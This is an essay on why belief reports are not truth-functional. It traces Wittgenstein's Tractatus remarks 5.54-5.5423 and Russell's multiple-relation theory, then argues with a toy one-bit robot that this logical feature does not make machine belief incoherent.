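# Belief Reports, Truth-Functions and Machines: Whether a Computer Can Coherently Be Said to Believe

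## What it means that a belief report is not truth-functional

A propositional attitude is a state such as believing, knowing, hoping or intending, which people report with a verb and usually a that-clause. A standard example, from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes*, is "Galileo believes that the earth moves". The report names a subject (Galileo) and an attitude (belief). The sentence embedded in the that-clause, "the earth moves", gives the content of the belief, which is what must be the case for the belief to be true. People routinely use such reports to explain and predict what others do, and they now make them about computers too, as when they say that a phone "thinks" it is in another city or that a chatbot "knows" the capital of Mongolia.

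Whether a computer can literally be said to believe something is mostly a question for the philosophy of mind, but one reason for doubt comes from logic. The words "and", "or" and "not" are truth-functional, meaning that the truth or falsehood of the sentences they apply to fixes the truth or falsehood of the whole. "Believes that" is not truth-functional, because whether someone believes a sentence isn't fixed by whether it is true. Anyone who holds that all meaningful propositions are truth-functional, as Ludwig Wittgenstein did in the *Tractatus Logico-Philosophicus* (1921), has to explain belief reports away. Since a computer's circuits work truth-functionally, talk of its beliefs can seem to be some kind of nonsense.

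### The four-function test

The two truth values are truth and falsehood, and an operator is an expression that turns one or more sentences into a longer sentence. *On Truth-Functionality* (Hill and McLeod, 2010) starts from W. V. Quine's definition, which says that a way of building compound sentences is truth-functional if the compounds match in truth value whenever their components do. In symbols, where v(p) is the truth value of p, an operator O is truth-functional if there is a single function f such that v(Op) = f(v(p)) for every sentence p. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sentence Connectives in Formal Logic* (2010) adds that f must stay the same across all the assignments of truth values under consideration.

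For an operator that takes one sentence, there are only four candidates for f, because the input has two possible values and f can map each to either of two outputs.

| p | Identity | Negation | Always true | Always false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | false | true | false |
| false | false | true | true | false |

Now take Ann, an adult with patchy geography.

| Embedded sentence | Its truth value | "Ann believes that ..." |
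|---|---|---|
| Paris is the capital of France | true | true |
| The Danube flows through Belgrade | true | false (she has never thought about it) |
| Sydney is the capital of Australia | false | true |
| The moon consists of cheese | false | false |

If the function were identity, Ann would believe every truth and no falsehood, and both the Sydney and Danube examples rule that out. If it were negation, she would believe only the falsehoods, and all of them, which the Paris example rules out. If it were "always true", she would believe the sentence about cheese, and if it were "always false", she would believe nothing. The two true sentences are enough to rule out all four functions, because they have the same truth value but the reports about them differ, and no function returns two outputs for one input. Occidental College's *Truth-functional vs. Non-truth-functional Operators* uses the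 same test with a man called Ignat, who believes that grass is green but may well not know which ski resort a magazine ranked top in 2016.

Quine's definition has a consequence that bears on machines. Benjamin Schnieder, the philosopher to whom Hill and McLeod are replying, noticed that it makes truth-functionality depend on accidents of history. Joan of Arc never spoke English, so "If Jeanne d'Arc ever said in English that p, then it is true that p" is true whatever p is, and the prefix counts as truth-functional. By the same reasoning, if a stone believes nothing, "this stone believes that" is false for every p and matches the last column of the table. Hill and McLeod therefore call an operator truth-functional only if its truth table exhausts its meaning. This excludes the Joan of Arc prefix, and it would exclude the stone prefix too, because "stone" and "believes" mean something beyond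 a column of values. Schnieder himself preferred to require that the compound have its truth value *because of* the component's truth value. Ann's reports fail on his definition too, since they are true because of something about Ann.

On any of these definitions, a subject with no beliefs produces a perfectly even pattern of false reports. The uneven pattern turns up only where the subject believes some things and not others, so it is hard to see how unevenness could be evidence that a computer believes nothing. (This treats reports about the stone as false. Somebody who thinks them meaningless needs a further reason, and the truth table does not supply one.)

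### Knowing, believing, intending

Some attitude verbs come closer to being truth-functional than others. "Knows" is factive, which means that "Ann knows that p" implies p. If p is false, the report is false too, so Ann does not know that Sydney is the capital of Australia, however sure she is. If p is true, the report may be true or false, since Ann knows about Paris but not about the Danube. Only two truth functions of p, identity and "always false", are false whenever p is false, so knowledge would be truth-functional only in someone who knew every truth or someone who knew none.

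Whether p is true or false does not settle whether "A believes that p" is true. In *The Philosophy of Logical Atomism*, Russell (1918) used the example of Othello, who believes that Desdemona loves Cassio. She doesn't, but the report that he believes it is still true. Russell contrasted believing with perceiving, which he thought went straight to the facts and so left no room for falsehood. He also argued that the truth of "p or q" depends on two separate facts, one for each part, while a belief is a single fact, so we cannot split "I believe Socrates is mortal" after "believe" and check the two halves separately.

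"Intends" behaves like "believes" here, although English usually gives it an infinitive instead of a that-clause. If Ann intends to wake her neighbour, the embedded sentence is "Ann wakes her neighbour". She may intend to wake him and fail, or wake him by accident without intending to. The two verbs differ in what philosophers call direction of fit. A belief is supposed to fit the world, while the world is supposed to come to fit a desire or an intention. So a false embedded sentence makes Ann's belief mistaken and leaves her intention unfulfilled, but it doesn't make either report false.

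### Swapping names, and swapping equivalent sentences

Replacing one name in a belief report with another name for the same thing can also change the report's truth value. "Hesperus" is an old name for the evening star and "Phosphorus" for the morning star, and both are the planet Venus. Kenneth Taylor sets out the puzzle in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional attitude statements* (1998), using the Babylonian king Hammurabi as his example. By Leibniz's law, if a = b, whatever is true of a is true of b. So if Hammurabi believed that Hesperus often rose in the evening, it should follow that he believed the same of Phosphorus. But he thought they were two heavenly bodies and that only Hesperus rose in the evening.

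Few people want to give up Leibniz's law, so it is widely accepted, Taylor writes, that "Hammurabi believed that ... often rose in the evening" is not simply a long predicate ascribing a property to a planet. Philosophers still disagree about what it is instead. Gottlob Frege held that a name in a that-clause stands for a way of thinking of the object. Swapping one name for another can change a report's truth value even when the verb is factive, such as "know". *Intuition and the Substitution Argument* gives the example of Lex Luthor, who can know that Superman is allergic to kryptonite without knowing that Clark Kent is, although both embedded sentences are true and concern the same man.

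Some philosophers, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitude Reports* calls Naive Russellians, deny that the swap changes the truth value. On their view, if Lois Lane believes that Superman is strong, then "Lois believes that Clark Kent is strong" is also true. It is merely misleading, because a hearer will gather that Lois would accept the words "Clark Kent is strong". This seems to give Lois contradictory beliefs, since she also believes that Clark Kent is not strong. Naive Russellians reply that a person is irrational only if she believes a proposition and its negation *in the same way*, and Lois doesn't. A common objection is that ordinary speakers would have to realise, at some level, that they mean more by such reports than they say, which seems unlikely. The question is still debated. Lederman (2021), in *Fine-grained semantics for attitude reports*, proposed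 a new account of names partly because an existing theory could not account for the natural reading on which "Plato did not believe that Hesperus was Phosphorus" is true. But even a Naive Russellian agrees that Ann believes one truth about Paris and lacks a belief about the Danube, so belief reports are not truth-functional whichever view of names is right.

Replacing a whole embedded sentence with an equivalent one can also turn a true report false. Two sentences are logically equivalent when logic alone guarantees that they are both true or both false. "Mary is eating an ice cream" is logically equivalent to "Mary is eating an ice cream, and John is either eating chips or not", but someone who has never heard of John can believe the first without believing the second. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hyperintensionality* (2021) uses this pair as an example about seeing. Its other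 cases use a wider notion, necessary equivalence, which holds between sentences that are true in exactly the same possible situations. "You have a 40% chance of succeeding" and "you have a 60% chance of failing" are equivalent in this sense, but psychologists who study framing find that people are readier to believe in a good outcome when they hear it put the first way. Fermat's Last Theorem and "If Kennedy was shot, then Kennedy was shot" are also necessarily equivalent, since both are true in every possible situation, but someone can believe the second without believing the theorem, which took centuries to prove.

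It helps to see how the failures come apart. The table takes "necessarily" as the comparison.

| Operator | Swap sentences with the same truth value | Swap proper names of one thing | Swap equivalent sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| not | no change | no change | no change |
| necessarily | can change | no change | no change |
| believes that | can change | can change (Naive Russellians disagree) | can change |

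The middle entry for "necessarily" relies on Ruth Barcan Marcus and Saul Kripke's view that a true identity statement between proper names is true in every possible situation.

Quine thought there was a connection all the same. Sayward, in *Quine and his Critics on Truth-Functionality and Extensionality*, defends his argument that if an operator tolerates swaps of set-theoretically equivalent sentences, and also tolerates swaps of terms for one thing, then it is truth-functional. The standard route is short:

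1. Take two true sentences, p and q. Let P be the set that contains the number 0 if p is true and is otherwise empty, and let Q be the corresponding set for q.
2. The sentence p is equivalent to "P = {0}", so put that in its place.
3. Since p and q are both true, P and Q are the same set. Replace the description of P with the description of Q.
4. The result, "Q = {0}", is equivalent to q. Put q in its place.

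If an operator allows every substitution in the argument, applying it to p and to q gives sentences with the same truth value. This also holds when p and q are both false, since both sets are then empty. "Ann believes that" is not truth-functional, so at least one kind of substitution must fail for it. Sayward objects that Quine's critics overlook the condition that the operator must allow every substitution. "Necessarily" is not a counterexample, because the argument substitutes elaborate descriptions as well as names like "Hesperus", and swapping descriptions can change the truth value of a sentence about necessity even where swapping proper names cannot.

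### The same failure where no mind is involved

Some operators that have nothing to do with minds also fail the truth-table test. "Necessarily, two and two make four" is true and "Necessarily, Paris is the capital of France" is false, though both embedded sentences are true. LibreTexts' *Truth functional connectives* makes the same point with "it is possible that". "Probably" fails too. Suppose a fair die is about to land on six. "It will land on six" and "it will land on more than one" are both true, but only the second is probable. "Because", which joins two sentences, also fails. Suppose a server crashed because its disk was full. If we replace "its disk was full" with "the Danube flows through Belgrade", which is equally true, the explanation becomes false. Engineers can still coherently explain why a server crashed, so failing the truth-table test is not enough to make a statement about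 a computer nonsense.

The words *intensional* and *intentional* are easily confused. A sentence context is *intensional*, with an s, if it is not truth-functional, or if swapping two names of the same thing, or two equivalent sentences, can change the truth of the whole. A state is *intentional*, with a t, if it is about something, as a belief about Venus or a fear of spiders is. The word does not mean "done on purpose" here. Either can occur without the other. "Necessarily" creates an intensional context but does not describe a state that is about anything. Looking at Hesperus is directed at something, but "looked at" does not create an intensional context here, because if Hammurabi looked at Hesperus then he looked at Phosphorus, whatever he thought he was doing.

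Roderick Chisholm tried to connect the logic of such sentences with the mind. In *Intentional Inexistence*, a chapter of his 1957 book *Perceiving*, he proposed to call a simple sentence with a propositional clause intentional if neither the sentence nor its negation implies that the clause is true or that it is false. "James believes there are tigers in India" passes, because there may or may not be tigers there whether or not he believes it. As a test for minds, however, this wrongly excludes "James knows there are tigers in India", which implies that there are tigers there, even though knowing is as much about something as believing is. It also wrongly includes "Probably there are tigers in India", which doesn't describe anyone's state of mind.

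Russell suggested calling verbs like "believe" and "wish" "propositional verbs". He disliked "attitudes" because it was a psychological term. All the examples he knew of were psychological, but he saw no reason to suppose that every verb of this logical form must be. He wasn't thinking of computers, but if he was right, we can't tell from the logical form of a belief report alone what kind of thing its subject has to be.

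A robot like the one described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's discussion of belief has a sentence in its memory meaning that water is a compound of hydrogen and oxygen. When asked what water consists of, it retrieves the sentence, processes it together with other relevant ones and gives a suitable answer. To find out whether the robot believes the sentence, an investigator has to examine the robot, not just check the chemistry. She also has to decide whether any such belief is about water only under that name, and whether the robot believes everything equivalent to the stored sentence. These questions may be hard to answer, but calling the belief report incoherent is a much stronger claim, that nothing about this robot or any other could make it true. Does the failure of truth-functionality, or either kind of substitution failure, make "this computer believes that p" incoherent,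 or only hard to establish?

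## Why the Tractatus has no belief operator

The suspicion that belief reports are nonsense rests on Wittgenstein's thesis in *Tractatus Logico-Philosophicus* that every proposition is a truth-function of elementary propositions. Elementary propositions contain no other propositions and are logically independent, so each can be true or false whatever the others are. An elementary proposition consists of names for simple objects, and it is true if the objects stand to one another as the names do. Wittgenstein gave no examples. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wittgenstein's Logical Atomism* (2004), when the philosopher Norman Malcolm later asked whether he had had any simple object in mind, Wittgenstein answered that he had been a logician, and that deciding such things was not a logician's business.

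The book consists of short numbered remarks, in which 5.541 comments on 5.54, and 5.5421 on 5.542. At 5.5 Wittgenstein claims that a single operation, which he writes N, produces every truth-function. N denies all the propositions it applies to, so N(p) is "not p" and N(p, q) is "neither p nor q". Repeating it gives the other logical words:

- N(N(p, q)) is "p or q", because it denies that neither is true.
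- N(N(p), N(q)) is "p and q", because it denies both denials.
- If N denies every proposition of the form "x is human" at once, the result is "nothing is human", and a second N gives "something is human".

Suppose that "Sydney is the capital of Australia" is elementary, and call it p. Applying N to p alone, however many times, yields only the four truth-functions of a single sentence (N(p, N(p)), for instance, is always false), and Ann's beliefs ruled out all four. So "Ann believes that p" can't be constructed from p using N. Either the report is constructed from other elementary propositions, or the thesis is false.

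At 5.54 Wittgenstein says that "propositions occur in a proposition only as bases of the truth-operations". Vilanova Arias (1999) points out in *Tractatus 5.54-5.5423* that Wittgenstein had by then already dealt with "not", "and", "all", "some" and identity. Belief reports were still a possible counterexample. At 5.541 Wittgenstein admits that "A thinks that p" seems at first sight to contain p in some other way, as if p stood in a relation to an object A. He adds in brackets that Russell and Moore had understood such sentences this way.

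### Russell's theory of judgment

G. E. Moore treated judging as a relation between a mind and what it judges. Levvis (1994), in *A critique of Tractarian semantics*, thinks that Wittgenstein accepted this view when he arrived in Cambridge in 1911, and lists several things it couldn't explain. One is how anyone can truly ascribe a false belief to someone else. In Russell's example, Othello falsely believes that Desdemona loves Cassio, so there is no fact of her loving Cassio for him to be related to. One could say that he is related to a proposition, which exists whether or not it is true, but by 1910 Russell no longer believed in such propositions.

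He proposed the multiple-relation theory instead. On this theory, judging relates a person to the separate things that the judgment is about. Othello's belief relates four items, and we can write it as

J(Othello, Desdemona, loving, Cassio).

Othello, Desdemona, Cassio and the relation of loving all exist, so Othello's belief that Desdemona loves Cassio has all its parts even when it is false. The belief is true if Desdemona, loving and Cassio also go together in a fact outside Othello's mind.

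An obvious difficulty is that the same four items would serve for the belief that Cassio loves Desdemona. Vilanova Arias explains that Russell first held that the judging relation has a direction, so that the order of the items matters, but later gave this up. Russell also added another item, the logical form. Lokhorst (1988), in *Ontology, Semantics, and Philosophy of Mind in Wittgenstein's Tractatus*, gives Russell's analysis of "A judges that a and b are similar" as J{A, a, b, similarity, xFy}, where xFy is the form "something and something have some relation".

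Wittgenstein objected that Russell's theory lets people judge nonsense. In January 1913 he wrote to Russell about splitting "Socrates is mortal" into Socrates, mortality and a form that joins them. If "mortality" is a name just as "Socrates" is, we can swap the two and get "mortality is Socrates". We would then need a theory of types, a set of rules about which kinds of expression can go where, to show that the result is nonsense. In a later, cruder example, the parts are this table, the book, penholders and the form xFy, and Russell's theory lets somebody judge that "this table penholders the book". At 5.5422 Wittgenstein says that a correct explanation of "A judges p" must show that it is impossible to judge a nonsense, and that Russell's theory doesn't do this.

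The University of Cambridge's *The Tractatus Lecture 4* reprints Russell's letters to Ottoline Morrell about Wittgenstein's criticism. On 21 May 1913 he wrote that Wittgenstein had refuted a theory of judgment Russell used to hold, but that the correction required was not very serious. Six days later he wrote that he couldn't understand Wittgenstein's objection to his new work, which Wittgenstein had put very inarticulately, but felt in his bones that it must be right. He never finished the manuscript of that work, *Theory of Knowledge*.

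On Levvis's account, Wittgenstein thought it neither possible nor necessary for Russell to add a rule that the item in F's place be a relation, because the structure of language already prevents the mistakes such rules are meant to prevent. In notes written before the *Tractatus*, he insisted that a report of a judgment must mention the whole proposition, and that mentioning only its constituents, or its constituents and form in the wrong order, is not enough. Vilanova Arias adds that in the 1913 manuscript Russell relied on the judging subject to explain how a proposition differs from a list of its parts, since the person who judges joins the parts together. But nothing in the theory stops a person from joining the table, the penholders and the book.

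Segatto (2021) also connects the objection with this problem, which philosophers call the unity of the proposition. He argues that most commentators misunderstand the objection because they credit Wittgenstein with a "substantial" conception of nonsense, on which words that each have a meaning can still combine into nonsense. Wittgenstein says at 5.4733 that a possible proposition can lack sense only because we have given no meaning to some part of it. On this "austere" conception, nobody has given "penholders" a meaning as a verb, so there isn't yet anything to judge. Russell's mistake would then be that his theory lets a meaningless string give the content of a judgment.

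### From 5.542 to 5.5423

Wittgenstein's own account, at 5.542, is that "A believes that p", "A thinks p" and "A says p" are of the form "'p' says p". He adds that this correlates two facts by correlating their objects, rather than correlating a fact with an object.

Vilanova Arias starts with saying, the easiest case. Suppose John writes "the circle is to the left of the square". His sentence is a fact, since it consists of certain words standing in a certain order. The circle's being to the left of the square is another fact. The word "circle" corresponds to the circle, "square" to the square, and the arrangement of the words to the arrangement of the shapes. This is Wittgenstein's picture theory, on which a proposition represents a possible situation because its elements stand for objects and are arranged as the objects would be in that situation. "Says" in "'p' says p" means only that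 the sentence represents things as being so. If the circle is on the right, John's sentence is false and the second fact doesn't exist. Vilanova Arias thinks Wittgenstein should have written "state of affairs" here instead of "fact", because it covers what is merely possible.

John can also believe this without writing anything, so something other than a written sentence has to picture the situation. Wittgenstein defines a thought as a logical picture of the facts. In a passage printed with his *Notebooks*, he says he doesn't know what the constituents of a thought are, but that it must have some which correspond to the words of language. He leaves it to psychology to find out more. So if Ann believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia, there should be some fact about her whose parts stand for the parts of that situation.

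Wittgenstein infers at 5.5421 that there is no such thing as the soul, or the subject, as "superficial psychology" conceives it, because a composite soul would no longer be a soul. The reasoning seems to be that a simple object has no parts that could correspond to the parts of a situation, so whatever represents the situation in Ann must be complex, and therefore can't be a soul in the superficial psychologists' sense. It is unclear which psychologists Wittgenstein had in mind. Lokhorst searched the literature of the period and found that all the major psychologists, including Franz Brentano and Wilhelm Wundt, regarded the soul as unified but not as simple. Wittgenstein denies only that a simple thing inside Ann has her thoughts, not that she has them.

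The requirement at 5.5422 is now easy to meet. A picture represents a possible situation, and there is no possible situation in which a table penholders a book, so nobody can have a picture of one. Wittgenstein calls a contradiction such as "it is raining and it is not raining" senseless (*sinnlos*), because it gives no information about the weather, but not nonsensical (*unsinnig*), because all its parts have meanings and fit together properly.

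In the last remark, 5.5423, Wittgenstein draws the outline of a cube, with the letter a at four corners and b at the other four. We can see it with the a corners in front or with the b corners in front, and he says that we really see two different facts. A list of the lines and corners would be the same both times. To perceive a complex, he says, is to perceive that its parts are combined in a certain way, and a list of Desdemona, loving and Cassio leaves out how they are combined.

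In these remarks, Wittgenstein denied that belief reports are a new way for one proposition to occur in another, so there is no operator "A believes that" to put alongside N. But at 5.5422 he still calls "A judges p" a proposition and asks for the correct explanation of its form. It is therefore misleading to say, as people sometimes do, that he excluded belief from logic. The conclusion that belief reports are nonsense requires a further argument.

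### Do belief reports make sense?

Commentators have long disagreed about this, and Vilanova Arias mentions a survey covering about forty of them. He thinks that belief reports, as Russell and Moore understood them, are nonsense. A proposition has to represent a possible situation, but "'p' says p" is meant to describe the connection between a picture and a situation, and this connection isn't itself a thing in the world that we could name. Wittgenstein says at 2.172 that a picture cannot represent its own form of representation and can only show it. So a belief report is an attempt to say what can only be shown. This reading also takes 5.54 literally, because a string of words that isn't a proposition can't be an exception to a rule about propositions.

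The main problem is that "Ann believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia" seems to be a perfectly good sentence. Lokhorst finds it utterly implausible that Wittgenstein thought otherwise, and Wittgenstein says at 5.5563 that the propositions of everyday language are logically in order just as they are. Vilanova Arias replies that we have to distinguish the attitudes, whose existence Wittgenstein never doubts, from the sentences meant to report them. This position is consistent, but it doesn't separate computers from people. If "this computer believes that p" is nonsense because "'p' says p" is, then everything we say about Ann's beliefs is nonsense too.

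Vilanova Arias and Levvis disagree about how much the remarks on belief reports matter to the rest of the *Tractatus*. Vilanova Arias thinks Wittgenstein could have left them out without serious consequences for his system. Levvis thinks the analysis of belief reports is the principal problem with the book, and that Wittgenstein's most important thesis was that no purely truth-functional theory of meaning is possible.

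One could also take a mixed view, on which some of these reports make sense and others do not. "John wrote the words 'the circle is to the left of the square'" describes marks on paper, and nothing in the *Tractatus* counts against it. "John meant that the circle is to the left of the square" brings in what the marks represent, so the argument about showing applies to it. Vilanova Arias allows psychology to describe how people make and use signs, but not the picturing relation itself. He also reports that Julius Weinberg took statements about psychological facts to be reducible to statements about behaviour, which would allow more of the reports to make sense. The *Notebooks* passage that leaves the constituents of thought to psychology gives the mixed view some support. But at 5.542 Wittgenstein gives "believes", "thinks" and "says" the same form, without suggesting that some of them make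 sense and others do not. The reports that the mixed view keeps are also not the ones we usually care about, since John might copy out the words without understanding them.

According to Lokhorst, Max Black and Robert Fogelin concluded instead that "A thinks that p" doesn't contain p as a subordinate sentence. If so, the report is no exception to 5.54, because it is not a case of one proposition occurring in another. The quotation marks around p on the left of Wittgenstein's formula support this view, since quoting a sentence is not the same as using it, but p also occurs on the right without quotation marks. Lokhorst objects that if the report contained no sentence it would be a structureless whole, whereas Wittgenstein says that every proposition is articulated. The view also fits badly with the earlier notes, where Wittgenstein insisted against Russell that the whole proposition must occur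 in the report.

David Favrholdt, quoted at length in Schang's *Wittgenstein's Attitudes*, tried to avoid the exception by arguing that "'p' says p" says nothing more than p. Taken literally, this can't be right as an account of belief reports, because a report of Ann's belief about Sydney would then be true only if the belief were true.

On the remaining reading, "A" refers to a collection of facts, and a belief report means that one of these facts is a picture with the sense that p. Lokhorst defends this view in detail and finds essentially the same idea in Irving Copi and Elizabeth Anscombe. (Vilanova Arias instead reads Anscombe as holding that belief reports describe the linguistic conventions behind picturing.) Lokhorst's reading explains why Wittgenstein talks about correlating two facts, and why he then immediately denies that the soul is simple. It also fits Russell's view of persons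 at the time, on which a name like "Socrates" stands for a complicated series of events, not one simple thing.

This reading suggests how "Ann believes that p" could fail to be a truth-function of p without being an exception to the general thesis. The relevant elementary propositions would be about Ann, not about Sydney. If they determine which pictures she contains and what those pictures represent, they determine what she believes, and Lokhorst proves a theorem to this effect within his formal version of the *Tractatus*. The analysis does not require the believer to be human, although Wittgenstein's later remarks on machines raise other issues.

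Lokhorst's reading has problems too. He admits a gap between 5.541 and 5.542, which he fills with material from the *Notebooks*, and he calls the comparison with "'p' says p" most unfortunate. By Wittgenstein's own standards, a statement about what a sentence means is nonsense, so Lokhorst has to treat the formula as a comment on what makes a belief report true, not as a translation of the report. He then reads "truth-operation" at 5.54 so broadly that "A thinks that" counts as one, alongside "not" and "necessarily". But at 5.3 Wittgenstein defines a truth-operation as the way a truth-function arises from elementary propositions, and no such operation takes us from p to Ann's believing it. It seems better to keep the idea that the report depends on facts about Ann and drop the claim that "Ann thinks that" is a truth-operator.

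Wittgenstein's account also leaves open what makes Ann's picture a belief rather than a doubt or a wish. Vilanova Arias notes that it covers having the thought that p but not the attitude someone takes to it. Lokhorst suggests that we could sort thoughts into kinds, or into separate faculties of the mind, but this is his addition to the *Tractatus*.

If I had to choose, I would favor a compromise, but no commentator here quite states it, so I claim only that the last reading fits 5.542 and 5.5421 best, while the nonsense reading fits 5.54 best.

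### Russell on extensionality

According to the principle of extensionality, replacing a sentence inside a longer one with another of the same truth value never changes the truth value of the whole. Lokhorst stresses that this is stronger than the claim that elementary propositions together determine the truth value of every other proposition. If "Paris is the capital of France" occurs in the ordinary way in the report of Ann's belief, then her beliefs about Paris and the Danube refute the principle.

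In his 1922 introduction to the Tractatus, Russell suggested that in a belief report the believed proposition "occurs as a fact, not as a proposition", though he warned against taking this too literally. According to Schang, Russell's 1923 piece "What is meant by 'A believes p'?" distinguished two ways for a proposition to occur in a longer statement. In "it is raining or it is snowing", the proposition "it is raining" expresses a fact, and only its truth value matters to the truth of the whole. But a proposition can also occur as a fact itself, as a form of words, and then the longer statement is about those words. A simple example would be "'It is raining' has three words". Russell put belief reports in this second group, so their failure to be truth-functional does not count against propositions that occur in the first way.

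Schang thinks that Wittgenstein could not have accepted this, because Wittgenstein recognised no functions of propositions except truth-functions. Vilanova Arias makes a similar complaint about the introduction, since Wittgenstein was trying to show that propositions occur in only one way. Another problem is that whenever a swap changes the truth value, a defender of the principle can say that the sentence was occurring as a fact. Without an independent test for when a sentence occurs as a fact, no example could refute the principle.

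Belief reports are also not about words in any simple sense. Hammurabi knew no English, so "Hammurabi believed that Hesperus often rose in the evening" can't be about English words that he said to himself. Russell allowed for this in the introduction, where he said that the fact in the believer could be a set of words, an image or the beginnings of a bodily movement, and that what matters to logic is the common element that lets them all mean the same thing. But we then need an account of what gives such different facts the same meaning, and the principle of extensionality doesn't provide one.

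### Wittgenstein's retreat

Meanwhile Wittgenstein had begun to doubt the theory that made belief reports a problem, starting with how it handled colours. A point in the visual field can't be both red and blue at once, so "this point is red now" and "this point is blue now" are not independent. In the *Tractatus* he therefore assumed that they were not elementary and that further analysis would uncover a logical contradiction between them. He compared the case to a particle's being in two places at once. Frank Ramsey objected in a 1923 review that a particle's being in two places at once didn't look like a logical contradiction either.

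In "Some Remarks on Logical Form" (1929) Wittgenstein gave up on finding the contradiction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the change to properties that come in degrees. Nothing can have exactly one degree of brightness and also exactly two. Analysing "exactly two degrees" as "this degree and that degree, and no others" fails because it treats degrees like little particles in the thing. If something had only one degree, it would then make sense to ask which of the two it was, which is absurd. Wittgenstein concluded that numbers must appear in elementary propositions, and that elementary propositions can exclude one another.

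A truth table for two independent propositions has four rows, all of them possible. If the propositions are "the point is red" and "the point is blue", the row on which both are true is impossible. The table still shows how "the point is red or blue" depends on its parts, but nothing in it explains why that row must be excluded. So some necessary connections between propositions do not come from truth-operations. This removes one reason for thinking that the truth-functional scheme must cover everything, but it doesn't show that belief reports fall outside the scheme, since the elementary propositions might still fix the truth of all the others.

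By 1932 Wittgenstein had found a problem with N as well. He had treated "everything is F" as the conjunction "a is F and b is F and c is F ...", assuming that what works for a short list also works for an endless one. In his Cambridge lectures he called this a mistake, like confusing a sum with the limit of a sum. To produce "nothing is human", N must negate indefinitely many propositions at once, so the mistake affects his account of what all propositions have in common. Anyone who calls "this computer believes that p" nonsense because it does not fit that account would first have to repair the account.

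## Whether a machine built from truth-functional parts can believe

If belief reports are awkward for a logic that recognises only truth-functions, they may look impossible for a machine that does nothing but compute them. The reasoning would go like this:

1. A digital computer only computes truth-functions of its bits.
2. "M believes that p" is not a truth-function of p.
3. So no statement of the form "M believes that p" can be true of a computer M.

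A bit is a component with two states, which engineers label 1 and 0. These labels correspond to "true" and "false" in a truth table. A search found no published defense of this argument, so it is best to treat it as a reconstruction.

Chisholm held in *Perceiving* that we never need intentional sentences to describe what is merely physical, but that to describe believing or expecting we need either intentional sentences or a special vocabulary that we need nowhere else. "The cash register knows that 7 and 5 are 12" is only an apparent exception, because we can say instead, without losing anything, that if you press the keys marked 7 and 5, the register will produce a slip marked 12.

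Chisholm thought that nobody had managed to define belief in people without using intentional sentences. Suppose Jones expects to meet his aunt at the railway station within twenty-five minutes. We might say he is in a bodily state that meeting her there would fulfil and not meeting her would disrupt. But Jones might meet her and take her for someone else, or he might go to the station thinking it was the bus terminal and be surprised to find her. To repair the definition, we have to add what he believes about the woman and the building, which requires intentional sentences again.

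This argument is about paraphrase and doesn't involve truth-functions. It also doesn't show that machine belief is incoherent. If we can describe a cash register fully without saying that it knows anything, we don't need to credit it with knowledge, but it doesn't follow that doing so would be incoherent. The paraphrase may also fail for some machines, just as it does for Jones.

### A door and a register

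Imagine a small robot, M, in a room with one door. All that matters about the room is whether the door is open, so one bit is enough to describe the room. M's memory is a one-bit register. At closing time, M crosses the room and pushes the door shut if the register contains 1, and stays on its charger if it contains 0. We stipulate that "M believes that the door is open" is true if the register contains 1 and false if it contains 0.

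| Door | Register | What M does at closing time | "M believes that the door is open" |
|---|---|---|---|
| open | 1 | goes to shut it | true |
| open | 0 | stays on its charger | false |
| shut | 1 | goes to shut it, and finds it shut | true (a false belief) |
| shut | 0 | stays on its charger | false |

The door is open in both of the top two rows, but the reports differ, so the report is not a truth-function of "the door is open". It fails the four-function test as the reports about Ann did. But the last column matches the register in every row, so the report is a truth-function of a different sentence, "the register contains 1".

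The argument for incoherence confuses two relations. Premise 1 relates bits in the machine to other bits, while premise 2 relates a report about the machine to the sentence embedded in the report. The conclusion follows only if we add that any report about a computer must be a truth-function of the sentence embedded in it. That can't be right, because if a printer has printed only "Paris is the capital of France", then "the printer has printed a sentence meaning that p" is true when p is that sentence and false when p is any other truth about Europe. The same reasoning would show that no computer could ever have printed a sentence.

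A machine built from truth-functional parts can also answer questions about p that are not truth-functional. A simple program can work through the truth table of "it is raining or it is not raining" and report that the sentence is true on every row. Given "it is raining", the program reports that the sentence is not true on every row, even on a wet day, when both sentences are true. It can give different answers for two true sentences because it works on the bits that spell out each sentence, and these carry far more information than the sentence's truth value.

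The robot's belief is only stipulated, and perhaps a one-bit device doesn't really believe anything. But the argument's only reason for denying that a computer can believe was that belief reports aren't truth-functional. The stipulated report isn't truth-functional either, so that reason doesn't show that the robot lacks belief.

### Memory and chance

The table takes the contents of the register as given. Suppose now that M has a sensor and looks at the door from time to time. When it looks, the register takes the value 1 if the door is open and 0 if it is shut. When it doesn't look, the register stays as it was. In symbols, with L for "M looks", D for "the door is open" and R for the register,

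new R = (L and D) or (not L and old R).

| Time | Door | Does M look? | Register afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8:00 | open | yes | 1 |
| 8:05 | shut | no | 1 |
| 8:10 | shut | yes | 0 |

At 8:05 the robot has a false belief, because the door has blown shut since it last looked. A second robot of the same design that had looked at 8:01, when someone had briefly closed the door, would have a 0 in its register at 8:05, even though both robots would be in the same room and neither would be looking. So if premise 1 means that a computer's state is a truth-function of its current input, the premise is false of any computer with a memory.

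The standard definitions of such machines allow for this. Israel (1985), in a review of *The Logic of Mind* by the philosopher R. J. Nelson, describes one common type, the Moore machine. It has finite sets of inputs, internal states and outputs. One rule determines the next state from the present state and input, and another gives the output for each state. The machine's state contains whatever it retains of its past.

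We can repair the premise by counting earlier bits as well. If we apply the robot's rule twice, we get

R₂ = (L₂ and D₂) or (not L₂ and ((L₁ and D₁) or (not L₁ and R₀))).

Each step adds the inputs from one more moment, so the register is always a truth-function of its starting value and all the inputs so far. This makes premise 1 true of M, but it doesn't help the argument. The report depends on the door's present state only when the robot is looking, and otherwise depends on how the door used to be.

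Some machines also make random choices, so one state and one input can lead to any of several next states. Israel defines the rules of such a machine as relations, not functions. *The Logic of Mind* takes human minds to be machines of this sort, with finite memories. A defender of premise 1 could count the result of each random choice as another input bit. Premise 1 would then again be true without conflicting with premise 2.

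### Nelson's account of expectation

Chisholm thought that if any intentional notion could be defined in non-intentional terms, it would probably be expectation. In *The Concept of Superautomaton*, a 1985 letter replying to Israel's review, Nelson claims that logical operations and the theory of machines are enough to analyse expectation and other intentional notions that apply to perception.

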